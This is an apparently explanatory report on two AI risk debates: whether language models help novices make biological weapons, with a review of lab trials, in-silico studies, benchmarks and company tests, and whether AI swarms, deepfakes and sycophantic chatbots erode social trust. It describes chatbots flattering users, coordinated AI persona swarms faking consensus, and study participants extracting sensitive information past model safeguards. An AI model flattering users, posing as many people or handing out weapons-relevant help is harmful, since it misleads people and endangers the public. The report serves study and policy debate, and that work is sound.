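Amodei replies that a Google search could never supply some key steps or much of the practical know-how. He says that by the end of 2023, language models already helped more than Google with some parts of the process. Sceptics then objected that the models could not help with the whole process. He expects that objection to fail too, and thinks most sceptics underestimate how fast the models are improving.

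The croissant bakers show how a chatbot could help even if every fact it used were already in print. A baker whose croissants come out flat may not know whether to blame the butter, the yeast or the oven, and a search engine is most useful to someone who knows what to ask. A chatbot can look at a photograph, ask how warm the kitchen was and suggest the most likely cause. Jia and colleagues describe "weak" tacit knowledge as expert judgement that can be put into words but is often hard to find. A chatbot can plausibly supply that kind of knowledge, but not the feel of the dough.

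The objection about the internet also fits poorly with the one about skill. If written information was never the main barrier, we can infer little from its being online about the danger of a tool that coaches people. A sceptic can hold both views only by treating an AI's coaching as just more written information, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) similarly asks whether AI really lowers the barrier of tacit knowledge.

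### Who would want such a weapon

After Aum's attacks, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. The best known was the political scientist Graham Allison. More than two decades later, no terrorist has carried out an attack on the scale they feared.

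One explanation is that very few attackers want these weapons. Making a biological weapon could take months of careful work, the maker might catch the disease, and nobody can aim an epidemic at a chosen enemy. Such a weapon also doesn't offer the military-style violence that many attackers fantasise about. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, adds that people find biological weapons disgusting and that the weapons' "boomerang risks" put off rational attackers. Even the Soviet Union never used the weapons from its huge programme in military operations. According to Bleek, Asahara came to suspect that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

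Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that planners should pay more attention to what attackers and governments actually do. They point to Russia's use of the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, which gets less attention than imagined attacks with AI-designed germs. They also regret that in 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database on non-state actors and weapons of mass destruction. They accept that concerns about AI may be valid, but want a proper threat assessment before these displace work on existing weapons.

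Amodei calls the lack of motive the "best objection" to his argument and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. He still considers it "very flimsy protection", because even a rare motive "only has to materialize once". A disturbed person's motives can change for no apparent reason, and ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He adds that advances in biology might one day make attacks more selective, which would remove one reason not to attempt them.

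Aum's history supports him on this point. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, so killing people indiscriminately was no drawback, and they kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures. Danzig compared the world's position to Russian roulette, because most cults' strange ideas lead nowhere, but then one cult's turn out to be deadly.

But a person or group that wants to cause a catastrophe may fail. Suppose a group like Aum appears once every 20 years and has a 1 in 50 chance of carrying out a mass-casualty biological attack. On average, one would succeed every 1,000 years. If AI tripled each group's chance, the average would fall to about 330 years, and if AI raised the chance to 1 in 2, it would fall to 40 years. The rarity of such groups therefore gives good protection only while most attempts fail.

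So few people may have tried because hardly anyone wants to, or because some want to but expect to fail. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and almost nobody with this training has used it to attack the public. That suggests the desire is extremely rare among people with at least the basic skills. It is weaker evidence about the untrained and undisciplined people Amodei worries about.

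Some people have already asked AI for help with dangerous biology. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes five cases that Anthropic published, one of which may have involved a state or military research group.

### Defenders and slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society gradually, because companies have to build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before it affects the economy. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. He says of the world's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

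Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that terrorists, too, will be slow to benefit from AI. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their view of misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance and on how much societies invest in resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match, and many have been free to download. Defenders benefited because they could run the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. For biology, they emphasise that an attacker with good information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make those harder to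 get.

AI could also help defenders directly. Jetelina expects it to speed up the analysis of new viruses and the development of vaccines and treatments. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat. Jetelina adds that viruses are rarely both very lethal and very contagious, a trade-off that is hard to overcome. Smallpox was an exception that spread well and killed roughly three in ten people it infected.

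Computer security is a poor guide to epidemics, however. A software company can patch millions of machines overnight, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Faster design would have saved very little of that time. The argument about slow diffusion therefore works against the sceptics here, because AI can't speed up much of the response until regulators, manufacturers and hospitals change how they work, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for them.

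For this reason, Amodei favours investing in biological defences but expects limited benefit from them until the technology improves. His pessimism applies less to anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person, so doctors can limit the harm by treating those exposed.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* challenges the comparison with electricity because gradual effects at first do not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, since avoiding slowing down defenders matters even more if AI is unusually powerful.

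### Do the companies profit from the alarm?

MIT Technology Review's *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing protections against AI-designed biological weapons are good enough. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for slower AI progress in September 2026. According to the article, this came days after a researcher announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

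Jetelina wondered whether the warnings were a ploy to raise the companies' value before they went public, and guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that warns the public its product is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Large companies may also find strict safety rules easier to meet than small rivals do.

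AI companies may have a commercial interest in warning about these weapons, but their warnings may still be right. Acting on the warnings also costs the companies money. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Others in the debate have interests too, since specialists in older weapons compete for the same defence budgets and biosecurity organisations depend on people taking the threat seriously.

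Amodei's motives matter when his claims are hard to check. His estimate of how much AI helps people make such weapons comes from Anthropic's own tests, so it needs outside confirmation. But readers don't need to trust him to see that a contagious disease can spread faster than a vaccination campaign.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that making a biological weapon takes more than information, but they disagree about the minimum an attacker would need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies the whole process of developing a weapon, while Jia and colleagues look for the simplest way to cause harm. Each approach biases the answer, because a full military programme will always look harder than a bare minimum. Comparing them would require knowing which of the difficult stages a small group could skip.

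They also disagree about whether advice in words can make up for a lack of experience. If it can't, better models should make little difference to what novices achieve in a laboratory. If it can, as Amodei argues, the gap between novices with AI and those without it should grow as models improve.

It is harder to find out why so few people have tried. If hardly anyone wants a biological weapon, making one easier to build would add few attempts. But if people who want one have held back because they expect to fail, attempts could increase quickly once they heard that AI had made success more likely, and no experiment can safely test that in advance.

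The disagreement about defence is over time. AI may shorten both the time an attacker needs to prepare and the time between the first infections and an effective response. The sceptics' case is much stronger if AI shortens the response time more, which depends largely on how quickly health authorities can detect an outbreak and get protection to the public.

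## Two views of what AI does to social cohesion

Researchers disagree about whether AI will weaken social cohesion, mainly because they disagree about how people will respond to it. Some worry that AI makes deception so easy, and private advice so agreeable, that people will lose the shared facts and mutual trust they need to cooperate. Sceptics reply that lies were already plentiful and that societies divide for reasons that predate AI. More hopeful researchers think AI can correct false beliefs and help opponents find something to agree on.

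### How AI could weaken trust

Political campaigns used to lack the staff to write a different message for every voter. A language model can write thousands of versions at almost no cost, and can infer a good deal about people from what they type. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, Matt Freear's 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, points out that AI systems can now analyse an audience, write for it and distribute the result, which used to be separate jobs. Tailored messages could weaken trust by setting groups against each other, for instance by telling one town that the next has taken its hospital money. Freear warns that people who realise software is constantly nudging them may also become more suspicious in general.

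One operator could also use AI to create a crowd of apparent supporters. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards a common goal while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to pose as Americans online, but its Twitter posts in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of them. Platforms could often catch older bots because many accounts behaved almost identically, but each member of a swarm could have its own slang, photograph and posting hours.

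The aim would be to fake public agreement. Suppose a woman reads 20 comments about a proposed clinic, 15 against it and five in favour. She has learned something about opinion in her town if 20 strangers wrote them, but if one operator wrote all 15 hostile comments, she has heard from only six people, five of whom want the clinic.

Fake agreement might bring people together for a while, but Schroeder and colleagues describe several ways swarms could still damage trust. Operators could tell each community a different story in its own way of speaking, making it harder for the communities to agree. They could drive journalists and politicians out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous. Once people know that many accounts may be artificial, they may stop trusting strangers online, including real people accused of being bots, so some operators might welcome exposure. Schroeder and colleagues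 call these pathways conditional because much depends on what platforms reward. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging.

AI can fabricate evidence as well as opinions. A realistic fake recording, or deepfake, of a police officer shooting an unarmed person could start a riot. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, pointed out that when people know recordings are easy to fake, someone caught on a real one can claim it is fake. They called this advantage the "liar's dividend" and noted that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes.

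Such doubt can be reasonable. Imagine a voter who thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister takes bribes, and who then sees a video of the minister taking one. If such a video is 100 times more likely to appear when the minister is guilty than when innocent, the voter should now be about 92% sure of the minister's guilt. If fakes are so common that the video is only three times more likely to appear, the voter should be just 25% sure. Even a genuine video would then leave the matter unsettled. Courts and newspapers would find their work harder, because they depend on evidence that both sides of a dispute will accept. A policy adviser quoted in *The Verification Crisis* (2026) feared that people would "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether".

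Trust could also decline without anyone trying to deceive. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A friend who hears about someone's quarrel with a sister may say that the sister has a point. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic chatbots were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and their users became less willing to repair the conflict. Users also trusted these chatbots more and were more inclined to use them again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them sycophantic. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), which is mainly about users with delusions, describes what is missing as "epistemic friction", the resistance other people offer when someone's beliefs go wrong.

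Finally, people may come to rely on separate AI sources and share fewer facts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect future AI agents to remember a user's history over long periods and to play a larger part in finding and interpreting information. People can look at a neighbour's newspaper but don't see what the neighbour's AI assistant says in private, so nobody else is likely to notice its mistakes. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the extreme outcome "atomisation", in which communities of belief break up into isolated pairs of one person and one AI, each with its own standards of truth. These people would find it hard to cooperate even if they felt no hostility towards each other.

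This is probably the most speculative of the five mechanisms, and it could have the opposite effect. If most people consult the same few chatbots and get similar answers, they may agree on more facts than they did when they relied on thousands of websites.

### Why sceptics expect a smaller effect

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits the spread of misinformation (false or misleading information) more than supply does. More misinformation would matter only if it were scarce or if people wanted more than they could find. But false stories are already free and plentiful, and the average internet user consumes very few of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to have little trust in institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but more popular in corrupt ones,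 which suggests that local conditions create the demand for them.

On this account, better fakes would not change much either. People have long been able to make convincing forgeries with Photoshop, but many propagandists still put a false caption on a real photograph, because that is good enough for an audience that likes the story. Reliable news also has a far larger audience than misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to overtake reliable news.

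Mass persuasion is also difficult. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes an American study in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. People usually adjust their views only slightly in response to new information, and they consider its source. A poor phone video shared by the BBC is more convincing than a polished one from a stranger. Trusted sources can also partly counter the liar's dividend, because a broadcaster that has checked the video of the minister can restore much of its value as evidence. Simon and Altay add that politicians denied awkward facts long before AI, and that their success depends mostly on whether people already trust them.

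Simon and Altay are less convincing on flattery. A flattering chatbot can reinforce people's existing opinions by leaving them unchallenged, even if it converts no one. Simon and Altay point out that people seldom change their politics to match a romantic partner's, so a chatbot companion is unlikely to convert its users. They accept that reinforcement could be a problem, but say it is already very common in social life and that most people still meet opposing views elsewhere.

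Sceptics look for the causes of division in politics and society. Simon and Altay emphasise party loyalties, social and economic circumstances, and politicians who lie or break democratic norms. Inequality and social media feeds that reward outrage are also plausible causes, since both existed before chatbots. Altay and Mercier (2026) argue in *Misinformation is a symptom* that polarisation and mistrust make misinformation appealing rather than result from it.

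Tay, van der Linden and colleagues reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (2026) that the influence runs both ways. If mistrust makes people receptive to falsehoods and the falsehoods then deepen the mistrust, AI could speed up an existing cycle. Ecker, Tay and colleagues had earlier disputed the claim that misinformation is rare in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025), arguing that the amount depends on the definition. A count that includes misleading claims by politicians and established newspapers will be much higher than one limited to invented stories on fringe websites.

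The demand-side argument is strong against the fear that AI will flood the internet with lies. It is much weaker against sycophancy, because people want others to agree with them and chatbots can now meet that demand at any hour. Nor does it fully address the worry about swarms, because people who don't want lies may still care what their neighbours seem to think. The difficulty of persuading people is also less reassuring when a campaign is meant only to confuse them, a strategy that Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, say has become more prominent.

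Most of the sceptics' evidence also comes from rich democracies with strong news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) share the sceptics' doubts about persuasion but expect AI to matter more where it lets groups with few resources produce propaganda or monitor people, and where a state controls AI development and can build its preferred account of events into the models.

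Both sides have reason to be careful about public warnings. Simon and Altay worry that voters who keep hearing that AI manipulates elections will doubt fair results. The liar's dividend implies that teaching people about deepfakes helps liars dismiss real recordings as fake.

### How AI might repair trust

The hopeful view starts from the same persuasive ability that alarms others. Simon and Altay, despite their doubts about mass persuasion, report that conversations with AI have reduced both belief in conspiracy theories and prejudice against undocumented immigrants. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to the particular reasons a person gives. The chatbot in the conspiracy study did not reduce belief in a real conspiracy, the CIA's MK-Ultra programme, which suggests that persuasion is easier when the facts support it.

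AI can also prepare people to resist rumours before they hear them. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested short AI-written arguments against five myths about that year's American election and found effects that lasted at least a week. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) compare such articles with chatbot conversations. Their co-author Sander van der Linden, a psychologist, also co-wrote the paper on swarms. The two views are compatible, because AI's effect on trust may depend on who uses it.

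In *The seven roles of generative AI*, Nygren, Spearing and colleagues (2026) see further potential in AI that facilitates discussion. A human mediator can listen to perhaps a dozen people at once, while an AI could read the opinions of thousands, draft a statement that most of them might accept and revise it after they object. Even participants who still disagreed might find their opponents more reasonable than they had expected.

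But the people who most need such help may not want it. Many conspiracy theorists already distrust Wikipedia, and Simon and Altay expect them to distrust chatbots too. AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots moved voters in either direction. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the most persuasive chatbots also gave the most false information. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning AI swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than civility and honest operators cannot impersonate people.

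### What each view predicts

| View | Belief change in experiments | Real elections | Trust over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | AI moves people towards falsehoods as well as truths, especially when many personas seem to agree | AI campaigns shift votes or make losers less willing to accept the result | Trust falls most among people who meet many fakes or rely heavily on chatbots |
| Sceptical | Effects are small, or depend on people paying unusual attention | AI has little detectable effect beside parties, politicians and the economy | Trust follows political and social conditions, with little extra decline due to AI |
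| Hopeful | Accurate arguments work better than false ones, and the effects last | Fewer people believe false rumours about voting | Trust holds up or recovers where people use AI to check facts and talk to opponents |

The sceptics accept that AI can change minds when researchers pay people to listen, but doubt that it will reach enough people outside the laboratory, so belief change in an experiment is weak evidence against them. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot changes the votes of 5 in every 100 people. A campaign that gets 1% of voters to talk to the chatbot changes 5 votes per 10,000 voters. If 30% of voters already discuss politics with chatbots, the same effect could change 150 votes per 10,000, enough to decide a close election if all the chatbots moved votes in the same direction. Simon and Altay report that 7% of people used generative AI for news in 2025 and expect the share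 to grow, so their argument from low exposure could weaken even if AI became no more persuasive.

Election results cannot fully test the worried view, because a fake like the Slovak recording could damage trust without changing who wins. Surveys of trust come closer to measuring cohesion, but trust in institutions was already falling in many countries before chatbots appeared, so a further fall would fit both the worried and the sceptical view. Knowing which kinds of trust fall would be more informative. If fakes make people doubt everything, trust should drop even in careful news organisations. Simon and Altay think people may instead rely more on sources they already consider reliable, in which case trust in unknown accounts would fall while trust in established news held steady or rose. Researchers who compare heavy and light users of chatbots will also have to find out whether distrust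 or heavy use came first, because people who already distrust others may be more likely to confide in a machine.

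## Do AI models help untrained people do dangerous biology?

Researchers have tested this question more closely than any other part of the weapons argument. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each asked people to plan parts of a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from the model, but they did not test whether participants could carry out their plans.

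In later experiments, AI helped beginners a great deal with difficult biology questions answered on a computer, but in the one large trial in a real laboratory, it helped them only a little, if at all. Researchers disagree about why the results differ so much and whether the laboratory result still holds for newer models.

### The Active Site trial

The laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading large language models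 (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The researchers treated the middle three as the core of the process. Each participant had an equipped laboratory and a goal but no instructions, and could not ask anyone for technical help. Participants had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

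Few people completed all three core tasks, which was the main result measured, and AI made no visible difference. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did slightly better at four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. If AI made no difference, luck would produce a gap in success rates at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But researchers who compare several tasks in more than one way should expect an occasional significant result by luck.

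Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered novices or helped them a lot. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they had not planned it in advance, but it uses much more of the data.

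They also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones. It still suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, though few finished in eight weeks. With more time, more of them might have finished.

There was little sign here that small gains at each stage multiplied into a large overall gain, though in principle they could. The pooled estimate of the gain from AI was 1.32 times for completing all three core tasks, no higher than for a single task. Perhaps the more able participants tended to pass each task with or without AI.

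More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells. Experts had expected this to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. This result supports Jia and colleagues' claim that beginners can pick up basic techniques in weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which means that some tacit knowledge was already available in free videos. The novices found assembling DNA much harder, although a good part of that task is choosing the right materials.

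### Why the trial could miss a doubling

Suppose AI doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 5% to 10%. With about 77 people in each group, we would expect roughly four successes without AI and eight with it. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, so a group expected to produce eight successes could easily produce five or 11. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If four people succeeded without AI, at least 12 would have to succeed with it to meet that standard in the test the researchers used. A trial of this size would probably miss a true doubling, because it would produce a significant result only about one time in four or five.

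Hong and colleagues calculated slightly higher chances of detecting an effect. Starting from the 6.6% success rate they observed without AI, they estimated about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, much higher rates than they found. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed in a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. If AI had helped as much as either the researchers or the people surveyed expected, the trial would very likely have shown it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore concludes only that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would matter for security.

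Amodei estimated a doubling or tripling in mid-2025. A doubling falls within the pooled range for a typical task, but a tripling falls outside it. However, his estimate covered several areas relevant to making a weapon, and the trial left out important parts of that process, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

Participants had it easier than a real attacker in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the equipment and supplies, and nobody had to hide from the police. But participants could not study at home, and many made poor use of the AI. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, says it is not yet known whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's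 effect in the real world. Participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging people to use it more might not have changed the result.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

At first, the trial looked like good evidence that a lack of practical skill held people back. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the others seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it.

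In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people recorded as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose plans could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original figures.

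The models often gave wrong advice about which pieces to choose, although this is computer work, where one would expect AI to be useful. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, roughly twice as many as did. The real number would probably have been lower, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, bad advice accounts for a large part of the failure at this task.

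The argument about tacit knowledge is weaker as models improve. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices cannot tell good advice from bad fits what happened in 2025 very well, but a novice who nearly always gets good advice has less need to tell the difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the team found, and that the models cope better with poorly written questions. They suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift.

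Correct advice might not have been enough. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed, and DNA assembly was only one of the three core tasks. Better answers on a computer also don't show what a novice would do with them, since people can misread good advice or give up. The internet group had no AI to mislead it but requested correct materials at a similar rate to the AI group, so the task was hard for everyone. Correct advice could well have put the AI group ahead, but only a new trial could show by how much.

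A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had found a similar mixture of help and error. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the AI contributed. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group but describes only two successes.

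An early version of the experiment used a model that could talk and see video, but it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final version used OpenAI's o1, which seemed not to have this problem, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should pay more attention to how AI helps or hinders people and less to statistical significance. That makes sense for a study of ten people, but governments that want to know the size of the risk will still need larger trials.

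### A much larger effect on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. "In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer problems that required code. Each of them was assigned to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

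People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the question sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

A fourfold improvement in accuracy can still leave people wrong most of the time. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post that criticises the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The written questions depended on only ten participants, and everyone knew when they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. These limitations cast doubt on the exact figure but seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

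The study and the Active Site trial used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models can't explain why one experiment found a fourfold effect and the other an effect of about 1.4-fold. Most of the gap probably comes from what people had to do after they got an answer. The comparison also fits poorly with Amodei's expectation that patient help over many weeks will matter more than help with facts. In 2025, people gained far more from AI on questions they could answer in hours than in eight weeks of laboratory work, though the models' mistakes may have hidden some of the benefit of patient help.

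Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. Some participants must have asked the wrong questions or overruled correct answers. This problem could shrink as people get used to AI, even if the models stay the same.

### Beating experts in an exam

Models do even better when they answer questions directly, without a human user. The best-known exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical problems in virus research, such as why an experiment has failed. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they mark all the true ones and none of the false ones. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR.

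Models that anyone can download have now outscored the experts too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, an American company that released the open-weight model Beam, compares 13 such models on this exam and three similar ones. It uses only the questions without images.

| Exam | Subject | Typical expert score | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory problems with viruses | 21% | 56% |
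| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 33% | 59% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 48% |

The experts' scores are low partly because the marking is so strict, and some experts answered only questions matched to their own fields. The exams used to help rule out danger, since a model that knew less than a virologist could hardly replace one. METR points out that the exams can no longer rule it out. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, because the Active Site participants mostly failed even though they had models that excelled at such exams.

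Newer tests are closer to real laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug and genetics laboratories and asked AI agents what to do next, giving them only what the scientists had known at the time. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

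This bears on Amodei's idea of AI as patient technical support, because a good adviser must know what to try after a failure. The best models of September 2026 were still clearly weak by this measure. But drug researchers often face questions that nobody has answered, whereas a novice following an established procedure mostly runs into problems that someone has solved before. A model that struggles with the researchers' questions may still handle the novice's problems well.

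Tests of AI models can also make laboratory work look tidier than it is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. ("Wet-lab" means work with real biological samples.) Earlier tests relied on images chosen for scientific papers, while working biologists deal with failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. Trained scientists report a similar gap. They use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

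Robots could narrow the gap by doing some of the handling, so their operators need less of the dexterity that Bajema and Zarka said AI could not replace. In one part of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. People fed the error messages back to the model until the programs ran, and all three attempts then produced the correct DNA. The test covered only one harmless procedure on one type of machine, and somebody still has to obtain the robot and its supplies.

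Companies have started to test how much of a laboratory process AI models can carry out by themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra that used three harmless organisms and simulated the whole process. Simulated results do not necessarily overstate what a model can do. The *ABC-Bench* programs worked better on the real robot than in simulation, apparently because the model did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator.

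### Company and government tests

AI companies have mostly tested whether their models help people write plans. Anthropic ran such trials before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that participants with the model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to add stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier studies of how much models help people had involved as few as eight to ten participants. Even the best plan in results Anthropic published earlier in 2025 contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

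In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates as part of its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The result suggests that AI also helps trained people, which matters because they already have some of the laboratory skills that Active Site's participants lacked. But Anthropic designed and ran these tests itself, and nobody tried to carry out the plans.

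The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a similar conclusion with its own tests. It reported in 2025 that leading models had overtaken PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems and could produce workable designs and protocols for parts of sensitive laboratory work. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general-purpose agents can recreate a specialised biology model when its developer has published only some of the details. If they can, keeping the original private will do less to prevent misuse.

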